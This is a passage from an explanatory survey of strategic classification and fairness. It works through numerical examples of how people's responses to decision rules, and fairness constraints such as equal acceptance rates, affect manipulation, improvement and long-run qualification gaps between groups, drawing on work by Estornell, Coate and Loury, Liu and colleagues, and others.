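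The learner can be worse off too, compared with a world where nobody can manipulate anything. In another of their examples, with linear costs, the average net gain from the decision works out as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation is impossible | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Manipulation, no subsidy | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Manipulation with a subsidy | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The learner also does best when manipulation is impossible. The subsidy recovers some of what it loses to manipulation, but not all of it.

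The harm comes from the higher threshold, so a learner that wants to help group B can offer the subsidy and promise to leave its decisions as they were. The paradox also depends on the changes being cosmetic. The learner raised the threshold to keep out unqualified members of group A, and it would have less reason to do so if they had really improved. (A subsidy for becoming qualified raises different questions.)

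### Costs that people impose on each other

Social burden adds up what each person would have to spend, assuming that other people's responses don't affect the price. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) returns to the example of parents who fill an attic with unread books. If every family does this, books are no longer cheap. Economists call such an effect on other people an externality.

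In one model, each person's payoff is the benefit of a higher score, minus the cost of their own changes, minus the harm that others' behaviour does to them. Each person's best response therefore depends on what everyone else does, so the learner has to predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of responses in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

In one of their cases, the risk of an audit rises as other people manipulate more. A university may not notice a few students who falsely claim to be top of their class, but a crowd of them will make it suspicious. Suppose each unit of a feature earns 1 and a change of *Δ* costs *Δ*². A person acting alone would choose *Δ* = 0.5. If the risk of an audit adds a cost of 0.9*Δ*² times the average squared change among the others, everyone settles at about 0.43. The threat of an audit reduces manipulation here at no cost to honest students.

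Gaming can also raise costs for honest people, as in immigration programmes that favour applicants who promise to settle in underpopulated areas. Canada has such a policy, and the share who remained was as low as 39% in one province. If many applicants move to these areas to improve their chances, rents rise for all newcomers, including those who always meant to stay. A count of what each applicant spends to qualify would miss the higher rent paid by someone who changed nothing. Rents also rise when the applicants who respond to the policy really do settle there.

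Hossain and colleagues prove that if costs grow with the square of the change and the externalities have a suitable shape, a unique equilibrium exists and a learner can compute it efficiently. They also assume that any two people harm each other equally. This assumption excludes the case that matters most for inequality, where rich families bid up the price of tutoring until poor families can no longer afford it. They leave the effect on overall welfare to future work.

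## Do fairness constraints still work when people respond?

To keep one group from falling behind, a learner can train its classifier to meet a fairness criterion, such as equal acceptance rates. It normally checks the criterion on past data from people who weren't responding to the new rule. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) show in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* that once people respond, a classifier trained to meet the criterion can treat groups less equally than one trained only for accuracy. They call this a fairness reversal.

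Their fair classifier maximises

(1 − *λ*) × accuracy − *λ* × |*M*<sub>A</sub> − *M*<sub>B</sub>|,

where *M*<sub>A</sub> and *M*<sub>B</sub> are the acceptance rates of two groups and *λ* is the weight on fairness. The same formula works with true positive rates or false positive rates. In most of their analysis, the learner can use group membership in training but not in decisions, where the law often forbids it. Every response counts as manipulation.

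### How a fair threshold becomes unfair

Suppose a learner applies one threshold to groups A and B, which are the same size. Group A tends to have higher scores. People in both groups can raise their scores by up to 0.2, at the same cost. The learner can narrow the gap in acceptance rates by being stricter or by being more lenient:

| Threshold | Accepted if nobody responds (A, B) | Gap | Accepted if people respond (A, B) | Gap |
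|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (ordinary) | 50%, 25% | 25 points | 80%, 60% | 20 points |
| 0.7 (stricter) | 30%, 20% | 10 points | 70%, 35% | 35 points |
| 0.4 (more lenient) | 80%, 60% | 20 points | 95%, 90% | 5 points |

On past data, the stricter threshold of 0.7 looks fairest because it rejects another 20% of group A but only another 5% of group B. However, the people it newly rejects are just below the threshold, so they can easily get back above it. At 0.7, 40% of group A and 15% of group B are close enough to get in by gaming. At the ordinary threshold, the figures are 30% and 35%, so gaming narrows the gap between the groups there.

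The lenient threshold stays fairer than the ordinary one after people respond, because nearly everyone in both groups can reach it. But it also accepts many unqualified people, so a learner optimizing for accuracy would choose a strict threshold instead.

Gaming can also reverse which classifier is more accurate. If people with scores of 0.6 or more are qualified, gaming leads the ordinary threshold to wrongly accept 30% of group A and 35% of group B, while the stricter threshold wrongly accepts only 20% and 10%. The classifier trained for fairness is now more accurate but less fair than the one trained for accuracy.

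Estornell and colleagues prove that when the fair threshold is the stricter one, some level of gaming ability always produces a fairness reversal, and some level, possibly a different one, produces an accuracy reversal. The result extends to several features if the fair classifier accepts only people whom the ordinary one also accepts. If people can make large enough changes, both classifiers accept everyone and the gap disappears. Reversals are most likely at moderate values of *λ*, which someone would choose to increase fairness without losing much accuracy.

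The classifiers in these results don't account for gaming. In the example, a learner that did could publish a threshold of 0.9, which would accept exactly the people who started at 0.7 or above and keep the gap at the planned 10 points. But everyone who started between 0.7 and 0.9 would have to game the classifier to be accepted, which adds to the social burden.

### How often reversals happen

The 2023 experiments used five standard datasets, on incomes, crime rates, law students, school grades and credit, with simulated responses. Reversals were common but not universal. Three cases with two features each show how much depends on the way a classifier achieves fairness:

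| Dataset | Accepted by the ordinary classifier | Accepted by the fair classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | Men 63%, women 45% | Men 42%, women 39% |
| Crime | White 84%, non-white 26% | White 62%, non-white 23% |
| Law students | White 64%, non-white 35% | White 62%, non-white 51% |

On the income and crime data, the fair classifier narrowed the gap mainly by rejecting people from the advantaged group, and this led to reversals. It also accepted fewer people from the disadvantaged group, so that group was worse off even before anyone responded. On the law school data, the fair classifier narrowed the gap mostly by accepting more non-white students, and it stayed fairer than the ordinary classifier over a wide range of gaming ability.

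*Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that for classifiers using a single feature, the fair threshold was stricter than the ordinary one in 30 of 36 combinations of dataset, feature and fairness measure. With many features, reversals were common on the law school and crime data but rare or absent on data about reoffending. The law school data produced reversals in some tests but not others, so the features and the training method matter as well as the population.

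Letting the classifier use group membership didn't prevent the reversals. In the 2023 tests, where people could also lie about their group if they were willing to make enough effort, the reversals were even larger.

### Keeping the constraint secret

A learner might hide its fairness constraint to keep people from exploiting it. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) describes a dilemma in which a public constraint can cause a reversal, while a private one leads the learner to reject qualified people.

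In the example, suppose the learner uses the stricter threshold of 0.7, but people believe it is still 0.6. Those who start below 0.6 improve only to 0.6 and are rejected. Those between 0.6 and 0.7 do nothing because they think they already pass. The learner accepts 30% of group A and 20% of group B, which is the intended gap. But it rejects qualified people who make up 20% of group A and 5% of group B, all of whom could have reached 0.7 if they had known the real threshold.

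Some people fall between these extremes, knowing part of the fairness rule and acting on their beliefs about the rest. The earlier results on partial disclosure suggest that the outcome then depends heavily on those beliefs, and the learner would need to know them for each group.

### What should be equal?

Acceptance rates may be the wrong thing to equalise in the first place. One alternative is to look at errors after people respond. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives each group its own cost function and chooses the rule whose worst group error is as small as possible:

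min<sub>*f*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> error<sub>*g*</sub>(*f*).

In the earlier example where raising a score cost group A 5 per unit and group B 10, this rule would choose a threshold of 0.75, where each group has a 5% error rate. If the groups are the same size, this doesn't reduce overall accuracy. If group A made up 90% of the population, though, the most accurate threshold would be 0.8, with an overall error of 1%, so equalizing the error rates would reduce accuracy by four percentage points. Even when the error rates are equal, only group B's errors are wrongful rejections.

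**Equal distance to acceptance.** Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, start from two people whose applications for a business loan fail. One could get the loan by taking a cheap course in money management, and the other would have to double their net worth. A person's recourse is the distance to the nearest features that the rule would accept,

*r(x)* = min<sub>*z*: *f(z)* = 1</sub> *d(x, z)*,

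and the constraint is that the average for rejected people must be nearly the same in both groups:

|*r̄*<sub>A</sub> − *r̄*<sub>B</sub>| ≤ *ε*.

Gupta and colleagues reject the objection that this lowers the standard for disadvantaged people, because that objection relies on the original standard being correct.

In 2019, researchers tested a way of narrowing the gap in recourse between groups on three credit datasets and one on reoffending. With support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, accuracy fell by no more than 1%. The gap fell by at least half on the training data, but by 0% to 55% on new data. Another method, for classifiers whose inner workings the learner can't use, reduced the gap on new data by 14% to 100% and lowered accuracy by up to about 7%.

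These tests measured distances but didn't simulate how people would respond to them. They also set the difficulty of changing each feature to 1 for everyone. If a change is twice as hard for group B as for group A, equal distances require twice as much effort from group B.

Equal distance can also conflict with equal acceptance. Suppose group B has ten rejected people who are on average 0.3 from acceptance, compared with 0.2 in group A. The learner can equalize recourse by redrawing its boundary to reject five more people in group B who fall just short of it. Group B's average distance then drops to (10 × 0.3 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 0.2, the same as group A's.

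Later updates to the classifier can also undo the benefit. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports a simulation that used Gupta and colleagues' method repeatedly. In one run, rejected people initially had to increase one feature to be accepted. Fifteen steps later, they had to decrease both features, so anyone who had followed the original advice had moved that feature the wrong way.

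**A fair chance to improve.** Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement*, consider a school that sets projects at different levels of difficulty. Each student works towards the nearest level above their current skill, if they can reach it, and all improvement is real. The school knows everyone's starting skill and how far they can improve. If *W<sub>g</sub>(T)* is the total improvement in group *g* with a set of levels *T*, the fairest choice is

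max<sub>*T*</sub> min<sub>*g*</sub> *W<sub>g</sub>(T)*.

This protects the group that improves least, without requiring groups to improve equally. For example, suppose a beginner has a skill of 0, an intermediate student has a skill of 5, and each can improve by up to 10.

| Project levels | Beginner improves by | Intermediate student improves by |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 and 15 | 5 | 10 |
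| 5 and 10 | 5 | 5 |

The two students improve equally only in the last row. But if the school dropped the project at level 5, the beginner could improve twice as much and the intermediate student would improve no less. Adding an easier project can reduce improvement because students choose it over a harder one.

There is no classifier in this model, so fairness has no price in accuracy. It can reduce total improvement instead. With one beginner and three intermediate students, projects at levels 5 and 15 produce the largest total, 5 + 30 = 35. The fairest choice by group totals is a single project at level 10, which produces 10 + 15 = 25. (Ahmadi and colleagues' results also hold for group averages, which don't penalise a group for being small.)

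Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if everyone can improve by the same amount and there are only a few groups, some set of levels gives every group at least a fixed fraction of the most it could have achieved if the levels had been set for it alone. When people differ in how far they can improve, this guarantee can fail completely. This limit is serious because groups with less time or money are likely to have less room to improve.

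**Equal desirable effort.** Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, let an outside party, such as a regulator, decide how desirable it is for people to improve each feature. The regulator also chooses a function *Δ(w)* that measures how differently a scoring rule *w* encourages desirable effort in two groups. The learner picks a tolerance *β* and the best rule for its own purposes that satisfies

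*Δ(w)* ≤ *β*.

The simplest case has one desirable feature with a weight of *w*. If a person who puts in effort *e* gains *we* from a higher score and loses ½*ae*² to the effort, their best choice is *w*/*a*. Suppose *a* is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, and the most accurate weight is 1. Group A then puts in 1 unit of effort and group B 0.5, a gap of 0.5. To reduce the gap to 0.2, the learner has to cut the weight to 0.4. Group A's effort falls to 0.4 and group B's to 0.2, and the score understates the feature's importance by 60%.

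So this criterion can conflict with the aim of helping the group that improves least. Imposing it cut Group B's effort by more than half, and perfect equality would require a weight of zero, at which nobody makes an effort. A regulator can avoid part of the problem by objecting only when a rule gives the disadvantaged group too little encouragement. Finding the best rule under such a one-sided constraint is computationally intractable in general, so Efthymiou and colleagues solve a more restricted problem and bound how much the learner loses as a result.

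It can also conflict with equal distance. Two rejected applicants may be equally far from acceptance, but one can get there most easily by paying off debt and the other by opening credit cards.

Efthymiou and colleagues also bound how much accuracy the learner gives up for a chosen tolerance. In experiments on income data, with groups defined by age, country or education, fairness reduced accuracy most when the groups differed in the features the regulator wanted people to improve. These experiments calculate people's responses from assumed costs, and the learner in the model knows each group's costs. If group B's *a* were really 4, the weight of 0.4 would leave a gap of 0.3, which is above the learner's limit, and the learner would not detect it.

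### Fairness between individuals

All of these criteria compare groups. Individual fairness requires similar people to have similar chances, which we can write as

|P(accept *x*) − P(accept *x′*)| ≤ *L* × *d(x, x′)*

for some fixed *L*. A fixed threshold fails this test, as noted earlier, but the 2026 paper on individual fairness in strategic classification shows that a randomised one can pass it.

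In the earlier lottery, the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 1 at 0.7. Nobody gains by raising their score when doing so costs 5 per unit. Two people who start 0.02 apart therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of acceptance.

If raising a score cost one group only 4 per unit, however, its members would gain by raising their scores to 0.7, and two people from different groups who started with the same score would have different chances. A flatter lottery would remove the incentive to raise scores but lead to more mistakes.

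### When people can manipulate, improve or do nothing

Accepting more of the disadvantaged group avoids fairness reversals, but it may also give people less reason to become qualified. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, by Sura Alhanouti and Parinaz Naghizadeh, examines this in a model where people can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Improvement always makes a person qualified. It takes more effort than manipulation but tends to raise a score further, though the gain from either is unpredictable.

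For example, suppose acceptance is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.2 and adds between 0.05 and 0.45 to a score, with every amount equally likely. Improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 0.45 and 0.85. The best choice depends on how far below the threshold someone starts:

| Distance below the threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.09 | Manipulate |
| 0.09 to 0.73 | Improve |
| More than 0.73 | Do nothing |

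Someone 0.05 short is certain to get in either way, so they manipulate, which has the lower cost. Someone 0.25 short has only a 50% chance if they manipulate but is certain to get in if they improve, which is worth the extra cost of 0.1. If improvement costs too much for the chance it adds, everyone who responds manipulates. At intermediate costs, some people further below the threshold than those who improve may also manipulate.

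Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 changes what people do. An unqualified person at 0.55 switches from manipulation to improvement. A qualified person at 0.75, who used to get in without doing anything, now has to manipulate. Someone at 0.05 used to improve and now gives up. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under certain conditions on scores and costs, the stricter threshold of a firm that anticipates responses admits fewer unqualified people who manipulate, and leads more people to improve if the cost of improving is low enough. But more qualified people also have to manipulate to get in.

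Fairness constraints can discourage people from improving. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, the firm can set a separate threshold for each group, and it equalises acceptance rates or true positive rates by raising the threshold for the advantaged group and lowering it for the other. If the disadvantaged group's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the person at 0.55 goes back to manipulating. They are still accepted, at a lower cost, but stay unqualified. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, over a range of thresholds where stricter rules encourage improvement, such a constraint reduces improvement in the disadvantaged group and increases it in the advantaged one. This happens even when both groups have the same costs.

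They then simulated responses using FICO credit score data, in which 34% of Black borrowers and 76% of white borrowers repay. When the firm ignored people's responses, both fairness constraints reduced the share of Black borrowers who ended up qualified. The firm also missed its fairness target because it had measured fairness before anyone responded.

When the firm anticipated responses, more people in each group ended up qualified, with or without a fairness constraint. Improvement also raised Black borrowers' scores, which brought the groups' acceptance rates closer together, so the firm could equalise them by lowering Black borrowers' threshold only modestly. Fairness and improvement can therefore increase together when improving is easy enough and the firm measures fairness on the population as it will be after people respond to its rule.

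The size of this benefit is much less certain. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that real improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, about 8% to 15% of the usual FICO range of 300 to 850. But in the simulation, unqualified people who improve gain 45% to 85% of the whole scale, which lets far more people reach the threshold by improving than the evidence suggests. The remedy also needs a separate threshold for each group, which the law may not allow.

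The firm in the simulation knows what each action costs and how much it is likely to add, and both are the same for Black and white borrowers. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) cites earlier research showing that people from minority groups often face higher costs when changing their features. If improvement cost Black borrowers more in the simulation, some of those who improve would manipulate or give up instead, and the firm would have to lower the threshold for Black borrowers further to equalise acceptance rates.

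## Can a single rule leave one group less qualified than another?

Most of the gaps between groups described so far came from differences that existed before anyone published a rule, such as lower scores or higher costs. Groups that start out identical can also end up unequally qualified, because people decide whether to learn a skill partly based on what they expect to gain from it. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) showed how employers' low expectations of a group can become accurate by removing its members' reason to invest in skills.

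This is a form of statistical discrimination, in which employers treat groups differently because group membership predicts productivity, not because they dislike anyone. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) describes two accounts of it. In models that follow the economist Edmund Phelps, groups differ for outside reasons, such as past discrimination. In models that follow Kenneth Arrow, including Coate and Loury's, the groups start out the same and come to differ because of what people believe about each other.

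### Low expectations that come true

The employer in their model sees an applicant's group and test result, but not whether the applicant is qualified. Suppose the test has three possible results, as in one of their examples. Qualified people pass 60% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unqualified people fail 80% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. The employer gains 1 by hiring a qualified person and loses 2 by hiring an unqualified one, so it hires only applicants who are at least two-thirds likely to be qualified. It hires everyone who passes and nobody who fails. It hires applicants with unclear results only if at least half of their group is qualified, because when exactly half is, the probability that such an applicant is qualified is (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2), or two-thirds.

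Suppose a job is worth 0.8, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both a majority and a minority group. People invest if the extra chance of a job is worth more than their cost:

| Unclear results | Hired if qualified | Hired if unqualified | Share who become qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer hires them | 100% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
| Employer rejects them | 60% | 0% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% |

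If employers believe that 64% of the majority and 48% of the minority are qualified, they hire the unclear cases from the majority and reject those from the minority, and the same percentages then become qualified. Both beliefs are correct, and more data would only confirm them, but the difference is not due to ability.

Employers and minority workers would both be better off if employers also hired minority applicants whose qualifications are unclear. But one employer who did so alone would change nothing, because people invest in their qualifications before they know which employer they will meet.

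Employers don't always lose from this, though. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) studies an employer who has to promote one of two workers, Michael or Wendy, and wants to limit the attention spent comparing them. In its example, Michael works hard and has an 80% chance of being productive, while Wendy doesn't and has a 60% chance. The employer saves attention by favouring Michael unless Wendy is clearly better, and promotes him 74% of the time when they are equally productive. Working hard would raise Wendy's chance of promotion by 8.1 percentage points, while slacking would lower Michael's by 9.8. If each worker values promotion at 1 and avoiding the effort at 0.09, Michael keeps working hard and Wendy doesn't start.

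When attention is costly enough, an employer who treats two workers alike gives neither enough reason to work hard, and discrimination can then be the employer's most profitable outcome. Echenique and Li show that a quota requiring equal chances of promotion eliminates this discrimination. But when discrimination is the most profitable outcome, the quota leaves only the equal outcome in which neither works hard.

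### Quotas and bonuses

Coate and Loury mainly asked whether affirmative action would end the stereotype. They model it as a rule that employers must hire the same share of each group. The rule can end the stereotype, but it can also make it worse. In the example, 64% of the majority are qualified, and employers hire all of them and a fifth of the rest, which is 71% of the group. If the minority is less than about 15% of the population, the cheapest way to comply is to keep hiring the majority as before and to hire the minority's unclear cases plus some of its members who failed.

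Someone who might get the job even after failing has less reason to become qualified. The minority's qualification rate drops from 48% to 44%, so employers have to hire even more people who failed, and the rate eventually settles at 36%. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Hiring rates are equal, but employers' opinion of the minority, which was already low, has fallen further and is still accurate.

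Their rough rule is that affirmative action will remove the stereotype if the test reveals little about who invested, or if becoming qualified is a poor investment for the average person even under the best incentives. The laboratory experiment in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) gave some grounds for optimism. It easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears, and where the theory predicted a patronising equilibrium, participants invested more than predicted.

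Paying employers to hire from the minority can backfire as a quota does, because it also leads them to lower their standard. Coate and Loury find it generally better to pay the workers who get the jobs. Suppose the government pays a bonus of 0.05 to each minority worker hired, which raises the value of the job to 0.85. Then 51% of the minority become qualified even while employers reject unclear results. Because this is more than half, employers start hiring the unclear cases, and the rate rises to 68%. If the government then withdraws the bonus, the rate falls only to 64%, and the stereotype does not return. However, the bonus has no effect if employers hire nobody from the minority, because workers then have no chance of getting it.

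The simplest remedy is to make employers treat applicants with the same test result the same way. If the minority is a tenth of the population, about 62% of all applicants are qualified. Employers who ignored group membership would therefore hire everyone with an unclear result, and both groups would reach 64%. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator rarely sees all the information behind a hiring decision. That objection is weaker for a classifier, because an auditor can change only the applicant's group and see whether the decision changes. The remedy also assumes that a test result means the same thing in both groups, which is often untrue.

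### The value of becoming qualified

Liu and colleagues drop that assumption. Write *w* for the reward of acceptance, *C* for a person's cost of becoming qualified, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates in that person's group. Someone who invests can expect *w* × TPR − *C*, and someone who doesn't can expect *w* × FPR. People therefore invest if

*w*(TPR − FPR) > *C*.

If *G(c)* is the share of people whose cost is below *c*, the group's qualification rate is

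*π* = *G*(*w*(TPR − FPR)).

This formula gives the 64% and 48% in the hiring example, using a reward of 0.8 and differences of 80 and 60 percentage points. Accepting more people from a group can weaken the group's incentive to become qualified if most of those newly accepted are unqualified.

The learner then retrains, as in performative prediction. It takes the new qualification rates as given and switches to whichever rule earns it the most, and people respond again.

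If some rule classifies everybody perfectly, the difference between the two rates is 1 in every group, and every group reaches *G(w)*, the highest possible qualification rate. With a single group, a nearly perfect rule gets close to that rate. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the reward is 0.6, and a correct acceptance gains as much as a wrongful one loses. If a rule exists with at most 1% errors of each kind, and between 10% and 90% of people are qualified at the start, then Liu and colleagues' bound guarantees that at least 54% will be qualified in the long run, compared with a maximum of 60%.

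### A score that means different things

Problems arise when each group has a perfect rule but no single rule is perfect for both. Suppose a college admits students by an exam score from 0 to 1, and some schools coach their students for the exam. Among uncoached students, the unqualified score up to 0.4 and the qualified score higher. Among coached students, the dividing line is 0.8. Scores are spread evenly on each side of the line. The two groups are the same size, and the college gains as much from a qualified student as it loses from an unqualified one. The reward is 0.6, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. The numbers come from Liu and colleagues' illustration of their theorem, but the coaching story is added here.

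| Threshold | Uncoached students accepted (qualified, unqualified) | Coached students accepted (qualified, unqualified) | Uncoached students who become qualified | Coached students who become qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.57 | 71%, 0% | 100%, 29% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 33%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 20% | 60% |

At 0.4, a coached student has a 50% chance of getting in without learning anything, so fewer coached students bother to learn. At 0.8, the college turns away two thirds of the uncoached students who did learn, so fewer uncoached students bother to learn.

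Whether a threshold is stable depends on the students who score between 0.4 and 0.8. In this range, all the uncoached students are qualified and all the coached students are unqualified. When the threshold is 0.4, the range contains 40% of the uncoached group and 35% of the coached group, so accepting everyone in it is worthwhile and the college stays at 0.4. When the threshold is 0.8, the range contains 13% of the uncoached group and 20% of the coached group, so the college keeps rejecting everyone in it. Both thresholds are stable, and each leaves one group far less qualified than the other.

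At about 0.57, both groups have the same qualification rate, and the college neither gains nor loses by moving the threshold. But this balance is unstable. If slightly more people in either group become qualified, the college gains by accepting the whole range, and the threshold drops to 0.4. If slightly fewer do, it jumps to 0.8.

Equal starting points don't prevent a gap either. If half of each group is qualified at first, the college chooses 0.4 and the uncoached students end up more qualified. If 40% of each group is qualified at first, it chooses 0.8 and the coached students end up more qualified. The college also has no reason to prefer the outcome with more qualified people. If each correct acceptance counts as 1 and each wrongful one as −1, the college averages about 0.33 per applicant at 0.8, where 40% of all applicants are qualified, and about 0.28 at 0.4, where 45% are.

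In this example, both thresholds are stable only if the reward is between about 0.55 and 0.69. With a smaller reward only 0.8 is stable, and with a larger one only 0.4 is. For some other dividing lines, neither threshold is stable. If the lines are at 0.3 and 0.5 and the reward is 0.7, a threshold of 0.3 produces qualification rates of 70% and 42%, so the college raises the threshold to 0.5. The rates then become 50% and 70%, and the college lowers the threshold back to 0.3.

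Unequal outcomes can arise even when the score doesn't favor one group. Liu and colleagues also study groups with identically distributed features in which different combinations of those features indicate qualification. For instance, references might be more informative in one group and grades in the other. The groups are symmetric, so neither has a disadvantage. If the learner gains more from a correct acceptance than it loses from a wrongful one, it still settles on the rule that suits one group perfectly, and the balanced outcome is again unstable. If it loses more from a wrongful acceptance, it keeps switching to the rule that suits whichever group is currently less qualified.

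### A separate rule for each group

The college can fix this by using a threshold of 0.4 for uncoached students and 0.8 for coached ones. It then makes no mistakes, and 60% of each group become qualified. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever each group has its own perfect rule, separate rules leave every group at least as qualified as any shared rule would.

But separate rules can do harm, as in the hiring example, where the test was imperfect. Employers who ignored group membership brought both groups to 64%, while employers who judged each group on its own record left the minority at 48%. The shared rule let the majority's record count in the minority's favor, and separate rules prevent this. Separate rules help if the same score means different things in each group, but they can hurt if the score means the same thing and one group has been discouraged from investing. Past data may show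 only that one group has a lower qualification rate, which is expected in both cases.

Separate rules may also be illegal. Patty and Penn distinguish disparate treatment, basing decisions on a trait such as race or gender, from disparate impact, a difference in outcomes between groups. US employment law forbids disparate treatment outright but permits disparate impact if its cause is closely enough related to job performance. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared a claim of disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was illegal.

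### Paying for people to become qualified

A learner or government could instead lower the cost of investing, for example by paying part of the tuition. Unlike the subsidies for manipulation discussed earlier, this changes people's labels. Suppose the college has settled at 0.8, where 20% of uncoached students and 60% of coached students are qualified, and a subsidy covers some of the uncoached students' costs:

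- **A quarter of the cost.** The qualification rate of uncoached students rises to 27%. The college keeps its threshold, so coached students are unaffected.
- **35% of the cost.** The rate rises to 31%, which is just enough to make a threshold of 0.4 more profitable. Once the college switches, 92% of uncoached students become qualified, but the rate among coached students falls from 60% to 30%.

If the larger subsidy ends, the uncoached students' rate falls to 60% rather than 20%, because the college has no reason to move away from 0.4. A temporary subsidy can therefore have a permanent effect, as the bonus did in the hiring example, but here one group gains at the other's expense.

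Liu and colleagues prove that lowering costs throughout a group always creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate than before, even when no rule is perfect. They don't prove that the learner and the group will reach this equilibrium, which may be unstable.

Direct subsidies can also be impractical. Coate and Loury point out that a regulator who could subsidise investment itself would easily break the stereotype, but they rule this out because they have in mind efforts such as studying hard at school, which a regulator can't readily observe. Tuition is easier to verify, but a student who pays it may still learn little.

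### Simulations with credit scores

In 2019 Liu and colleagues tried both remedies on the US credit scores that Milli and colleagues also used. Qualified and unqualified borrowers' scores overlap heavily in every racial group, so no rule comes close to separating them perfectly. Borrowers invest here by acquiring the means to repay, for example by finding a stable job.

When costs were spread evenly, separate thresholds made white and Asian borrowers more qualified and Black and Hispanic borrowers less qualified, but the differences were under three percentage points. The effects were much larger in a test with Asian and Hispanic borrowers, where the researchers chose cost distributions that let a group's qualification rate settle at more than one level. If the initial rate was too low or too high, separate rules left one group far less qualified than a shared rule did.

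They then subsidised Black borrowers' costs. This generally raised the group's qualification rate under both shared and separate rules, but large subsidies lowered other groups' rates. When the average cost for Black borrowers fell below 0.35, compared with 0.6 for everyone else, their own rate also began to drop. Under separate rules, the process had by then stopped settling and was moving in a cycle.

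The simulations use real scores but invented costs and responses. Liu and colleagues say that their assumptions may not be realistic for lending and that nobody should read the results as policy advice. A test on a real application would require randomised trials. The simulations do show that the theory's odder predictions, such as cycles and separate rules that backfire, don't depend on artificially neat score distributions.

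### When people can't choose their label

Liu and colleagues' model assumes that anyone who pays the cost becomes qualified, but they point out that a good business owner can default on a loan because of a recession. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the choice to pay with probabilities. A person's chance of being qualified in the next period depends on their group, whether they are qualified now, and whether the learner accepts them. These probabilities combine willingness, cost, luck and support from other people without separating them.

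If a rule accepts a share TPR of qualified people and FPR of unqualified people, and *T<sub>yd</sub>* is the probability of being qualified next time for someone with label *y* and decision *d*, the next qualification rate is

*π′* = *π*[TPR × *T*<sub>11</sub> + (1 − TPR) × *T*<sub>10</sub>] + (1 − *π*)[FPR × *T*<sub>01</sub> + (1 − FPR) × *T*<sub>00</sub>].

Acceptance can work in two directions. It may give people a leg-up, as when a first loan lets someone build a business, or it may leave them with less motivation to stay qualified. Suppose that with a leg-up, 90% of qualified people stay qualified if the learner accepts them and 70% if it rejects them, while 30% of unqualified people become qualified after acceptance and 10% after rejection. Where acceptance reduces motivation, swap the figures for acceptance and rejection. If the learner keeps the same rule, the qualification rate settles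 at:

| Effect of acceptance | Strict rule (accepts 50% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people) | Lenient rule (accepts 80% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 38% | 53% |
| Less motivation | 58% | 48% |

Accepting everyone would raise the leg-up rate to 75%, but in Liu and colleagues' model it would leave nobody qualified. The two models have opposite implications for leniency, so choosing a rule requires knowing which model better describes the applicants. A small business loan may do more to make someone creditworthy than the hope of getting one, but for a medical licence, the incentive to study beforehand surely matters more.

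The direction also determines the long-run effect of fairness constraints. Zhang and colleagues consider groups whose features have the same distributions but who respond differently to decisions. Requiring equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates narrows the gap in qualification if acceptance helps people become or stay qualified, and widens it if acceptance reduces their motivation. In both cases, the group that was behind stays behind. If the groups would have become equally qualified without a constraint but their features have different distributions, either constraint creates a gap. These results assume that the process has a single equilibrium.

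Sometimes no threshold can make the groups equal. With the leg-up figures above, a group's rate can only settle between 25% (if the learner rejects everyone) and 75% (if it accepts everyone). Another group with better support might never fall below 80%. The remedy then has to change the probabilities, for example through training for people who get loans or help for those who don't. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the probabilities raises the long-run qualification rate. The 2024 paper *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* also takes this approach, and notes that most earlier models change only the approval rates and treat the background conditions as fixed.

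Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in 2020. On credit data, when acceptance made borrowers more likely to be qualified later, equal acceptance rates generally led to a smaller long-run gap in qualification rates than equal true positive rates did. The gap grew when the researchers gave Black borrowers worse odds of becoming or staying qualified. On data about reoffending, where the decision was whether to detain someone, qualification rates oscillated instead of settling in 29% of the settings in which detention made later reoffending less likely.

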